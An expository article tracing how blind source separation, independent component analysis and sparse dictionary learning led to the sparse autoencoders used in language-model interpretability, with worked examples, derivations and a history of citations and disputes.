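# Source separation, sparse coding and adaptive filtering as precursors to interpretability

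## Recovering hidden signals from their mixtures

Blind source separation recovers hidden signals from measurements that mix them. "Blind" means that the engineer knows neither the signals nor the proportions of the mixture. The field developed within signal processing in the 1980s, and people use its methods on overlapping voices, on recordings of brain activity and in digital communications. By 2021 researchers had begun to apply closely related mathematics to language models as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Here the measurements are the numbers that a model computes on the way to its output, and the hidden signals are the properties of the text that those numbers supposedly encode.

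### Two speakers and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, start from a room in which two people talk at once and two microphones record them. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two voices at some instant, and x₁ and x₂ for what the microphones pick up. If echoes and delays are small enough to ignore, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂

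x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

The voices are the sources. The four weights depend on how far each speaker sits from each microphone, and together they form the mixing matrix A, so the two equations shorten to x = As. The first column of A holds the first speaker's two weights, one per microphone, and the second column holds the second speaker's. The recording is the first column times s₁ plus the second column times s₂.

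If A is known, recovering the voices takes only school algebra. Hyvärinen and Oja use an example matrix with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). Suppose the voices have values s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2. The microphones then record x₁ = 2·1 + 3·2 = 8 and x₂ = 2·1 + 1·2 = 4. Anyone who knows the four weights can solve these equations for the voices, which gives s₁ = (3x₂ − x₁)/4 = 1 and s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 2.

In the blind case there is only the 8 and the 4, plus a long series of such pairs from other instants. Some facts about the sources are then lost for good, because several different accounts produce the same reading:

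| Account | s₁ | Column of s₁ | s₂ | Column of s₂ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | (2, 2) | 2 | (3, 1) | (8, 4) |
| First source doubled | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | (3, 1) | (8, 4) |
| First source with its sign reversed | −1 | (−2, −2) | 2 | (3, 1) | (8, 4) |
| Sources in the other order | 2 | (3, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | (8, 4) |

Each change fits the recording equally well at every instant, so a longer recording does not help. The loss is usually harmless, since a voice at twice the volume is still the same voice. By convention, Hyvärinen and Oja give every source a variance of 1 and let the columns of A account for the differences in scale.

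A worse ambiguity is that the recordings themselves would also pass as sources, with values 8 and 4 and columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). So would any reversible blend of the true voices, provided that the matrix undergoes the inverse change. Ruling these answers out requires an assumption about the sources. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that they are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of another. If that holds and the sources also meet a condition on the shape of their distributions, only scale, sign and order remain undetermined. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data determine it up to harmless changes of this sort.

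### More sources than sensors

Suppose a third person, with column (1, 3), joins the two speakers, and both microphones read 4. Even someone who knows A exactly cannot tell who is talking, because two equations cannot determine three unknowns. The readings could come from the first speaker alone at level 2, the second and third together at level 1 each, all three at levels 1, ½ and ½, or infinitely many other combinations.

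*Blind Source Separation* (Kofidis, 2016), a tutorial that dates back to 2001, lists "at least as many sensors as sources" among the field's standard assumptions. Kofidis points out that noise violates this assumption. Separate random noise at each of M microphones acts like M additional sources, so N voices with noise amount to M + N sources at M microphones.

We can recover a definite answer by also assuming sparsity, which means that only a few of the many possible sources are active at any moment. If people in this room rarely talk at the same time, the most plausible explanation is that only the first speaker is talking, at level 2. This answer may still be wrong, because the second and third speakers talking at level 1 would produce the same reading.

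When the matrix A has more columns than there are measurements, its set of columns is overcomplete. Researchers then usually call the columns atoms, the matrix a dictionary, and the list of source values behind one measurement its sparse code.

### Four older lines of work

Adaptive filtering goes back to 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published the least-mean-squares rule. An adaptive filter compares its output with a target signal and adjusts its weights slightly after each sample to reduce the error. Engineers use these filters to remove mains hum from heartbeat recordings, with a second input that carries the hum. Unlike blind source separation, the method needs this second input, but it can adapt to changing conditions.

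Blind source separation does not need the second input. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten began working on it in the mid-1980s with a small network that learned to separate mixed signals. By the time of Kofidis's tutorial, its applications ranged from fetal heartbeats to astronomical images.

Independent component analysis (ICA) turned source separation into a precise statistical problem, that of finding a linear transformation of the data whose outputs are as independent as possible. In its basic form, it assumes exactly as many sources as sensors. Hyvärinen and Oja trace the definition of ICA to Jutten and Hérault in 1991 and to Pierre Comon in 1994.

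Dictionary learning deals with the overcomplete case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces its history to signal-processing researchers of the 1990s, who began by asking how to write a signal with a few atoms from a given dictionary. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the atoms themselves from natural images, and found that they resembled the response patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex. Better methods for learning a dictionary followed in 2000 and 2006.

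### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer has a vector of numbers called its activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, that vector has 512 entries. Many studies take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output.

Most entries in such a vector do not stand for a single recognisable property of the text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a layer of 512 neurons in a small model and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

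Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They supposed that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation would then be the sum of the directions of all features present, each weighted by the feature's strength. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

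Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

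Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This cross-talk does little harm when features are rare and seldom occur together. The trade-off improves greatly in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are no more features than neurons. If the hypothesis is right, an activation is a mixture with more sources than sensors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) formulated the problem this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They supposed that each activation is a sparse linear combination of unknown "ground truth"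 features, and noted that finding those features is then equivalent to sparse dictionary learning.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input from a sparse code. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has two parts:

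encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is an activation with d entries, and z is its code, whose n entries are the latents. Normally n is much larger than d. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_pre from the activation, forms one weighted sum for each latent and adds a bias. The ReLU function then replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each column of W_dec by its latent, adds up the results and puts the offset back. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

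L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that ReLU alone does not make the code sparse enough, because it lets small positive values through. Ideally, the second term would penalise L0, the number of latents active on a given activation. But that count does not respond to small changes in the weights, so gradient-based training cannot learn from it. The sum of absolute values avoids this problem, but it pulls every active latent towards zero, including those that ought to be large.

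Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their encoder is z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre)), where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at k, and the loss is the squared error alone. They trained such an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k, so each token uses a very small part of a dictionary that size.

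The scale ambiguity from the two-microphone example also arises here, and the L1 penalty makes it a problem for training. Halving every latent and doubling every column of W_dec leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Training could keep lowering the penalty this way indefinitely without making the code any sparser. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues fixed every column at length 1. ReLU removes the sign ambiguity because it allows no negative latents, so a property and its opposite need separate latents.

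| | Two microphones | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What one observes | x, the readings at one instant | x, the activation at one token |
| Number of sensors | number of microphones | d, the width of the layer |
| Hidden values (the role of s) | s, the voices | z, the latents |
| Mixing weights (the role of A) | A, one column per speaker | W_dec, one column (atom) per latent |
| Way back from x to the hidden values | the inverse of A | the encoder |
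| Sources compared with sensors | equally many | usually many more |
| What singles out an answer | independence | sparsity |
| How the scale is fixed | sources have variance 1 | atoms have length 1 |

In practice, the two settings differ most in how they recover the sources. ICA assumes a square mixing matrix A, so once it has found A, it can recover the sources with the inverse. No linear map can invert an overcomplete dictionary, so an encoder has to be trained to estimate the sources. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, while Gao and colleagues let the two sets of weights diverge during training. ICA can also be applied to language models. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) fitted it to activations of GPT-2 Small and of two models with about two billion parameters, which meant assuming that a layer has no more sources than dimensions.

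Another difference, which the notation doesn't show, is that the two people in the room certainly exist, while Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. A low loss doesn't settle this question. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat recovering hidden structure as a separate outcome from the reconstruction and sparsity that training rewards.

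### Five assumptions

Anyone who reads the latents of an SAE as recovered sources relies on some or all of the following.

- Independence. ICA rests on it openly. The SAE loss has no term for it, but the L1 penalty simply adds up the latents one by one and takes no account of which of them tend to occur together.
- Sparsity. Basic ICA can do without it, while an overcomplete dictionary cannot. The TopK version adds a stronger claim, that every token calls for the same number of latents.
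- Linear mixing. Elhage and colleagues are careful here: a feature may depend on the text in as complicated a way as one likes, and only the step from features to activation has to be a weighted sum. Barez and colleagues regard even this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite counterexamples.
- Stationarity, meaning that statistical properties stay the same over time. Kofidis lists it for the sources and takes the mixing to be constant as well. If a speaker walks across the room, A changes. An SAE applies one fixed dictionary to every token, whether it comes early or late in a document, and whether the document is a poem or a computer program.
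- A known number of sources. In the square case the microphones supply it. For an SAE the researcher has to choose, and Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on the same layer. Good reconstruction cannot make the choice, because, as Gao and colleagues observe, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reproduce every activation perfectly and contain no structure at all.

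## How the methods reached language-model research

Bricken and colleagues write that their decomposition of an activation into features "is not new" and that dictionary learning commonly uses such matrix factorisations. Researchers in different fields often arrive at the same mathematics independently, so a shared equation does not show who learned it from whom. Better evidence is a citation with a stated purpose, a reused algorithm, or a researcher who worked in both fields. On that evidence, interpretability borrowed directly from sparse coding and dictionary learning. Its link to ICA is mostly common ancestry, and adaptive filtering gave it little beyond what it gave neural networks in general.

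### From the visual cortex to BERT

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode their input to remove redundancy. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a separate report on each point would mostly repeat the others. Olshausen and Field built on this idea in 1996 when they learned their dictionary of image atoms. A year later Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied ICA to natural images and obtained similar edge-like patterns. In 2000 Michael Lewicki and Sejnowski presented overcomplete dictionary learning as a generalisation of ICA, so the two methods were known to be closely related long before anyone used them on a language model.

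Olshausen took part in that later step too. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper with Juexiao Zhang and others that applied dictionary learning to word vectors. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied it to BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. Its four authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun of Facebook AI Research.

Each layer of this BERT model holds 768 numbers per token. Yun and colleagues pooled the activations from all layers and learned a single dictionary for them, which let them follow one atom through the network. For each activation, they searched for the non-negative code that minimized squared error plus an L1 penalty, the same loss that SAEs later used. They then improved the dictionary while keeping the codes fixed, and alternated between the two steps. Unlike an SAE, which computes codes in one pass through its encoder,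 they ran a fresh search of up to 1,000 steps to find them.

One atom responded to the word "left" in any sense at the bottom of the network, but by layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb, as in "he left the room". A simple classifier using only the strength of this atom could tell whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This comparison covers only one word, and the researchers had picked the atom as an example. Another atom responded to conversions between units, such as inches to centimetres. Of the 200 tokens that activated it most, none fitted the pattern at layer 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10.

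Reference lists show only part of this route. Yun and colleagues cite three earlier papers on word vectors but nothing by Olshausen and Field.

### ICA as an autoencoder

Machine-learning researchers had meanwhile taken up sparse coding to learn useful features from unlabelled data, and much of the work came from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford. Honglak Lee, Alexis Battle, Rajat Raina and Ng published faster sparse coding algorithms in 2006, and Ng taught the sparse autoencoder in his 2011 lecture notes. His version penalizes each hidden unit when its average activity over the whole dataset differs from a small target, such as 0.05, whereas the L1 penalty acts on every data point separately. In 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest hidden values. Gao and colleagues later took their TopK rule from this work.

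The Stanford group also connected the autoencoder with ICA. In 2011 Quoc Le, Alexandre Karpenko, Jiquan Ngiam and Ng published *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*. They started from a standard form of ICA for whitened data, meaning data whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance:

minimise Σⱼ g(wⱼ·x), on average over the data, subject to WWᵀ = I

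Here wⱼ is row j of the matrix W, and g is a smooth function similar to the absolute value, so it favours outputs that are usually close to zero. The constraint keeps the rows at length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Without it, W could shrink to zero, or every row could converge on the same source. But a space of d dimensions can hold only d perpendicular rows, so this form of ICA cannot learn an overcomplete dictionary.

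Le and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty on reconstruction error:

minimise λ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + Σⱼ g(wⱼ·x), on average over the data

Now call the outputs z = Wx, and rebuild the data as x̂ = Wᵀz. Take g to be the absolute value and divide everything by λ, which does not move the minimum. The quantity to minimise becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/λ)‖z‖₁

This is the SAE loss, for an autoencoder with tied weights, meaning that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder.

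The reconstruction term replaces the constraint. If B = WᵀW − I, the reconstruction error is Bx. When the whitened data have mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Bx‖² is the sum of the squared entries of B. For a square W, that sum is zero only if the rows have length 1 and are orthogonal, which is the original ICA constraint. The sum can still reach zero when W has more rows than the data have dimensions, so the method extends to overcomplete dictionaries.

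Cunningham and colleagues used an encoder z = ReLU(Mx + b) and a decoder x̂ = Mᵀz, with the rows of M fixed at length 1. Without the ReLU, the bias b and the fixed lengths, this is Le's model with M in place of W. The ReLU makes a large difference, though. Take three atoms in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and an activation (1, 0) that lies exactly along the first of them:

| | Length of each atom | Code | Reconstruction |
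|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction ICA | 0.82 | 0.82, −0.41, −0.41 | (1, 0) |
| Tied SAE with zero bias | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |

Both models rebuild the activation perfectly. The linear encoder needs all three atoms because it outputs zero only for atoms at right angles to the activation. The ReLU removes the two negative values and leaves one active latent.

Cunningham and colleagues arrived at nearly the same equations through sparse coding, so the equivalence doesn't show that interpretability researchers got the SAE from ICA. They gave three reasons for tying the weights: the direction that detects a feature should resemble the one that represents it, tying halves the memory, and it leaves no doubt about which direction to interpret. None of these comes from ICA. They ran ICA as a comparison method and attributed its lead over the other baselines to its search for non-Gaussian directions,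 but they cited neither Le's paper nor any other on ICA.

### Word vectors and image classifiers

Before transformers, language researchers commonly gave each word the same vector in every context. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted such vectors into sparse overcomplete codes. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2018 that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and used sparse coding to recover them. Yun and colleagues give the example of "apple", whose vector breaks down into 0.22 "mobile & IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 "other". Also in 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to interpret word vectors, five years before the papers that made sparse autoencoders popular.

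Elhage and colleagues cited neither these decompositions nor the work on BERT. They cited research on word vectors for analogies such as king − man + woman = queen, as evidence that features correspond to directions. A year later, Bricken and colleagues credited the earlier decompositions, including the one by Yun and colleagues. They described that dictionary as undercomplete, meaning it has fewer atoms than dimensions, although Yun and colleagues wrote that theirs typically has more.

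Another precedent is *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and colleagues, which used non-negative matrix factorisation to sort the neurons in a layer of an image classifier into a few groups. Each activation is then a weighted sum of those groups, with no negative weights, and a person can inspect a handful of groups instead of hundreds of neurons.

Olah was later the corresponding author of both *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, but the link between the methods is weaker. The factorisation summarised a layer with fewer components than neurons, while an overcomplete dictionary uses more. Elhage and colleagues cite the 2018 article, but for its "semantic dictionary", an interface that describes an activation through the recognisable features of individual neurons.

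### What the superposition and SAE papers borrowed

The reason for expecting features to be sparse came from vision science. Elhage and colleagues cite a section titled "Why Sparseness?" in Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper, and Bricken and colleagues cite a section of the same name. The argument carries over easily from images to text, because most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, just as most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge.

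Elhage and colleagues used theory from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a long sparse list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. They adapted a theorem by Khanh Do Ba, Piotr Indyk, Eric Price and David Woodruff to their toy network. If the network can accurately recover any list of n features of which at most k are active, and its weights meet a technical condition, then its hidden layer needs at least on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For 10 active features out of a million, this expression is about 115, which must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

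The bound permits an enormous number of features, n, if the number active at once, k, stays small as n grows. If each feature is active with a fixed probability, however, k grows with n, and the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. This new limit on superposition comes directly from an old theorem.

The analogy is imperfect because compressed sensing assumes that the matrix is known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this unrealistic for neural networks and turns to sparse coding, which has to learn the matrix as well. Theorems about that harder problem came later, from Alekh Agarwal and colleagues in 2014 and Arora and colleagues in 2015. Elhage and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues cite neither paper, but *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites both.

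The algorithm was the last part of these methods to reach language-model research. Elhage and colleagues called the search for feature directions a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, but cited no particular method for solving it. They warned only about engineering problems. For a large model, the data would form a matrix of roughly millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and researchers would not know in advance how many features to look for.

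Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge took up the problem later in 2022, in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They cited Olshausen and Field and two later works for sparse coding in general, and chose an autoencoder with an L1 penalty as one of the simplest methods that would scale. They tested it on artificial activations generated from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together.

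The autoencoder found the true directions almost perfectly across a nearly tenfold range of penalties. It also worked with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true one. The results on a small language model looked different enough that further experiments were needed before drawing conclusions.

Conjecture's researchers were slightly surprised that the method worked on artificial data. They had thought that an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well and still miss the features that generated them, and a couple of researchers they spoke to had not expected it to work either. For theoretical support, they cited chapter 3 of a 2022 textbook by John Wright and Yi Ma, which proves that L1 minimisation can recover a sparse code when the dictionary is known. This proof covers only part of what an SAE does. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same book for the claim that an L1 penalty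 can recover the true features. They credit their method to Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and the Stanford algorithms of 2006.

Bricken and colleagues first tried several of the older algorithms on toy problems and on small networks for handwritten digits, and ran into overfitting. They gave two reasons for choosing the SAE, a weaker method. It could handle the 8 billion activations on which they trained, and they feared that the classic methods might be "too strong". The exact version of the problem is computationally intractable, so a single layer of a network cannot be solving it, and a powerful search might find features that the language model itself could never use. An SAE resembles such a layer, so they expected it to have similar abilities.

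Personal contacts support the same account. Trenton Bricken commented on the Conjecture report, and later argued for SAEs within Anthropic and wrote the first implementation there. In 2023 he and Olshausen co-authored *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, and Olshausen commented on a draft of *Towards Monosemanticity*.

By 2024, papers on SAEs routinely acknowledged this ancestry. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described dictionary learning as a standard method before applying SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Gao and colleagues traced the idea from Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang's 1993 work through Olshausen and Field to Makhzani and Frey. Bricken and colleagues had mentioned Makhzani and Frey's rule among attempts to build networks with cleaner internal representations, but Gao and colleagues used it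 to train their SAEs.

Adaptive filtering has no comparable citation trail. None of the 57 references in Elhage and colleagues' paper concerns adaptive filtering or ICA, and Cunningham and colleagues cite nothing on adaptive filtering either. Adaptive filtering is indirectly connected to SAEs through training. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams extended Widrow and Hoff's least-mean-squares rule to networks with hidden layers, and SAEs learn with a later refinement of that procedure. Almost every other neural network does too, including the language models that SAEs analyze, so the connection is very distant.

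### The dispute over rediscovery

In early 2023 the computer scientist Stephen Casper published *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts that criticised interpretability research within AI safety. Casper argued that this community was relatively isolated and had reinvented or renamed topics that others already studied. One example was superposition, which Casper saw as closely related to entanglement. Researchers had worked for years on disentanglement, trying to train models so that each dimension of the internal representation holds one factor, such as the lighting in an image or the rotation of an object.

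In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe separated the technical meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" from its cultural ones, in which the phrase identifies a community that grew up around AI safety. Researchers in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models for years before this community formed. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the division between the two groups at least as much to culture as to method.

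The criticism that interpretability researchers renamed older ideas applies to superposition more than to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both say that they are doing dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues likewise wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea", and discussed compressed sensing, disentanglement and neuroscience at length. They added in a footnote that they had found no established term in the neuroscience literature for their idea of features as directions, and that this might be "due to ignorance on our part".

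Bricken and colleagues argued that their work differs from disentanglement because disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while the superposition hypothesis holds that there are more features than dimensions. If that is true, forcing each neuron to hold one feature would discard most of them.

They had also tried to build models without superposition, in some cases by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, because this can lower the loss. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text might have four equally common properties, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the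 neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two properties, even without superposition.

This is a good reply to the claim that superposition is only a new name for entanglement, but it does not answer the complaint about neglected literature. Gaps in the reference lists of Elhage and colleagues and of Cunningham and colleagues partly support that complaint, although Bricken and colleagues soon filled some of them.

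Some of the critics and the researchers they criticised have since come closer to agreement. Saphra co-authored the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which describes SAEs as "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning". The survey also counts earlier research as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, including studies from the 1980s and 1990s of what small neural networks had learned.

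## Separating sources by statistical independence

### Position and speed in one nerve

In 1982 Hérault, Jutten and Bernard Ans discussed with neuroscientists how vertebrates sense their own movements. Receptors in the muscles report on a joint through two kinds of nerve fibre. One kind responds mainly to the joint's position and the other mainly to its speed, but each carries some of both. Jutten (2024), in *Separation of sources*, writes the two signals as

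x₁ = a₁₁p + a₁₂v

x₂ = a₂₁p + a₂₂v

where p is the position and v the speed, with a sign for its direction. These are the equations of the two microphones. The question was how a brain that knows none of the four weights could recover p and v.

The proposal was to look for statistically independent outputs. Jutten calls the assumption of independence "strange", because speed is the derivative of position, but defends it by arguing that position at a single instant gives no information about speed at that instant. For example, a knee bent at 40 degrees may be bending further, straightening or keeping still.

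This defence needs a qualification, because uncorrelated signals can still be dependent. The average of p times v over a recording equals half the net change in p² divided by the length of the recording. For a joint with a limited range, that average shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer, so position and velocity are uncorrelated. But if the joint swings like a pendulum, it moves fastest in the middle and stops at each end, so its position does reveal how fast it is moving, though not in which direction. Hyvärinen and Oja give a simpler example, a pair of variables with four equally likely values: (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their correlation is zero, yet whenever one of them is non-zero the other must be zero.

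Hérault and Jutten's solution, which they presented in 1985, was a small feedback circuit. Each output is one measurement minus a weighted copy of the other output:

y₁ = x₁ − c₁₂y₂

y₂ = x₂ − c₂₁y₁

After every sample, the circuit corrects its two weights:

Δc₁₂ = μ g(y₁)h(y₂)

Δc₂₁ = μ g(y₂)h(y₁)

Here μ is a small step size, and g and h are two different odd functions, such as a cube and an arctangent. The weights settle when these products average to zero, as they do for independent outputs with symmetric distributions.

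The functions g and h have to be nonlinear. If they returned their inputs unchanged, both corrections would be μy₁y₂, so weights that started equal would stay equal. The correct weights, a₁₂/a₂₂ and a₂₁/a₁₁, would be equal only by coincidence. Learning would also stop as soon as the outputs were uncorrelated. With a cube, the updates also depend on averages such as that of y₁³y₂, which can be nonzero even when the correlation is zero.

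The rule tests independence only approximately. In the four-point example, the outputs are dependent, but one or the other is zero at each point, so every correction is zero. According to Jutten, no one had yet proved in 1985 that the rule converged or that independence was enough to identify the sources. In their 2001 textbook with Juha Karhunen, Hyvärinen and Oja recall that the idea had little influence outside France in the 1980s, when most of the attention went to backpropagation and other new neural network methods.

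### Centring, whitening and rotating

Later methods split the problem into steps. The first is to centre the data by subtracting the mean of each measurement. The next is whitening, which the two-microphone example illustrates. With mixing-matrix columns (2, 2) and (3, 1) and sources of variance 1, the first microphone has a variance of 2² + 3² = 13, the second has 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. We can measure these three numbers from a long enough recording, but the mixing matrix has four unknown weights, so we need one more number to determine it.

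Whitening uses the three known numbers to transform the readings into new coordinates z that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Then z = Ãs for some new mixing matrix Ã. Since the sources are also uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance matrix of z is ÃÃᵀ, which must equal the identity matrix. Ã is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and the missing number is its angle.

With n sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2. For an activation with 768 entries, the number falls from 589,824 to 294,528. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem of ICA.

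Whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so correlations cannot identify the rotation that separates the sources. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of two sources is usually closer to Gaussian than either source alone. ICA therefore searches for the rotation whose outputs are least Gaussian.

A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian, negative for flat distributions and positive for spiky ones with heavy tails. A sparse source, which is usually near zero and occasionally large, has positive excess kurtosis.

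Suppose that two sources each have excess kurtosis κ, and that an output at angle θ is y = s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ. Its excess kurtosis is then κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which gives:

| Angle | Uniform sources | Sparse (Laplace) sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first source alone) | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 22.5° | −0.9 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90° (second source alone) | −1.2 | 3 | 0 |

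For both uniform and sparse sources, the value is furthest from zero when the output is a single source. For Gaussian sources it is zero at every angle, and no other measure would do better, because the joint density of two independent Gaussians with variance 1 depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. The cloud of data points therefore looks the same from every angle, and any pair of perpendicular outputs is independent.

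Information theory justifies seeking non-Gaussian outputs more firmly than the central limit theorem does. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated outputs of variance 1, the mutual information between the outputs, which measures dependence of every kind, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. A variable's negentropy is the amount by which its entropy falls below that of a Gaussian with the same variance, so making the outputs less Gaussian in this sense is the same as making them less dependent.

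### At most one Gaussian source

Georges Darmois published the key theorem in 1953, long before anyone worked on source separation. It is also named after Viktor Skitovich. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent sources are independent of each other, every source with a non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

Comon used this theorem in the early 1990s to show when ICA works. If the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian and the mixing matrix is invertible, then any linear outputs that are independent of one another are the sources, up to order and scale.

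After whitening, each output is a weighted sum of the sources, and the lists of weights for any two outputs are perpendicular. If a source contributes to two outputs, the product of its two weights is non-zero. These products sum to zero over all sources, so at least one other source must also contribute to both outputs. By Darmois's theorem, both of these sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is Gaussian.

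Jutten notes that when several sources are Gaussian, the columns of the mixing matrix for the non-Gaussian sources can still be identified from independence alone, but not those for the Gaussian sources. Other information, such as how each source changes over time, can make Gaussian sources separable. Comon's guarantee does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear, even if the sources are non-Gaussian.

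If a joint's movements formed a stationary Gaussian process, its position and speed at each instant would be exactly independent, as Hérault and Jutten assumed, but it would be impossible to separate them using only their independence at each instant. Jutten recalls that engineers in 1985 rarely considered independence itself, because they usually assumed Gaussian signals, for which being independent is the same as being uncorrelated.

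### Infomax and FastICA

Interest spread after Bell and Sejnowski published their infomax algorithm in 1995. It passes each output through an S-shaped function that squeezes it into a fixed range, and adjusts the weights to maximise the joint entropy of the results. Within a fixed range, entropy is highest when all combinations of values are equally likely, which also makes the values independent. Other researchers later proved that infomax is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation if the S-shaped functions match the distributions of the sources. A rough match is enough, but Hyvärinen and Oja warn that the results are completely wrong if the method treats spiky sources as flat or flat ones as spiky.

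FastICA, the algorithm that most studies of language models use, avoids the need for a hand-tuned step size. It starts with a random direction w of length 1 in the whitened space and replaces it with

w_new = E[z g(w·z)] − E[g′(w·z)] w

where E is the average over the data and g is often the hyperbolic tangent. FastICA then rescales w_new to length 1 and repeats the step until the direction stops changing. To find many components, it updates many directions at once and keeps them perpendicular.

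This choice of g corresponds to measuring non-Gaussianity with log cosh y instead of y⁴, which makes a large difference when the data contain outliers. If one value in a million is 100 standard deviations from the mean, it adds 100⁴/1,000,000 = 100 to the average of y⁴, but only about 0.0001 to the average of log cosh y. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function can serve as the measure, so users can choose a robust one.

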